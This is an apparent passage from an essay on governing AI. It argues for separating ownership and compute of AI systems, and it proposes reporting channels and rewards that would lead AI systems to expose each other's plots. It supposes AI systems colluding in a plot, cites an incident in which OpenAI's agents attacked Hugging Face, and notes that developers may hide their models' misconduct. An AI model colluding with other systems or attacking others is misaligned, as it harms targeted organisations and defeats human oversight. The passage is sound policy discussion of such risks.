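The systems would need separate owners, because an owner can alter or switch off all of its models at once. Separate ownership may not be enough if one company owns the computers the models run on. SpaceX, for example, rents computers to its competitors Anthropic and Google, and might be able to cut off a rival when it mattered most. Pacing makes separation harder to enforce, because developers would have to cooperate on delays while competing in everything else. A law could allow them to agree on waiting periods and safety tests but not on prices, mergers or joint control of models.

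Finally, each system would need someone to report the others to, and a reward for doing so that it values more than its share of a successful plot. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, no objection seems to have reached anyone who could act on it. The auditors that companies have promised to hire and the warning channel between Washington and Beijing could pass on such reports, although both were intended for people to use. A developer may prefer to keep its own model's misconduct quiet, so a system's reports should also go to someone outside the company.
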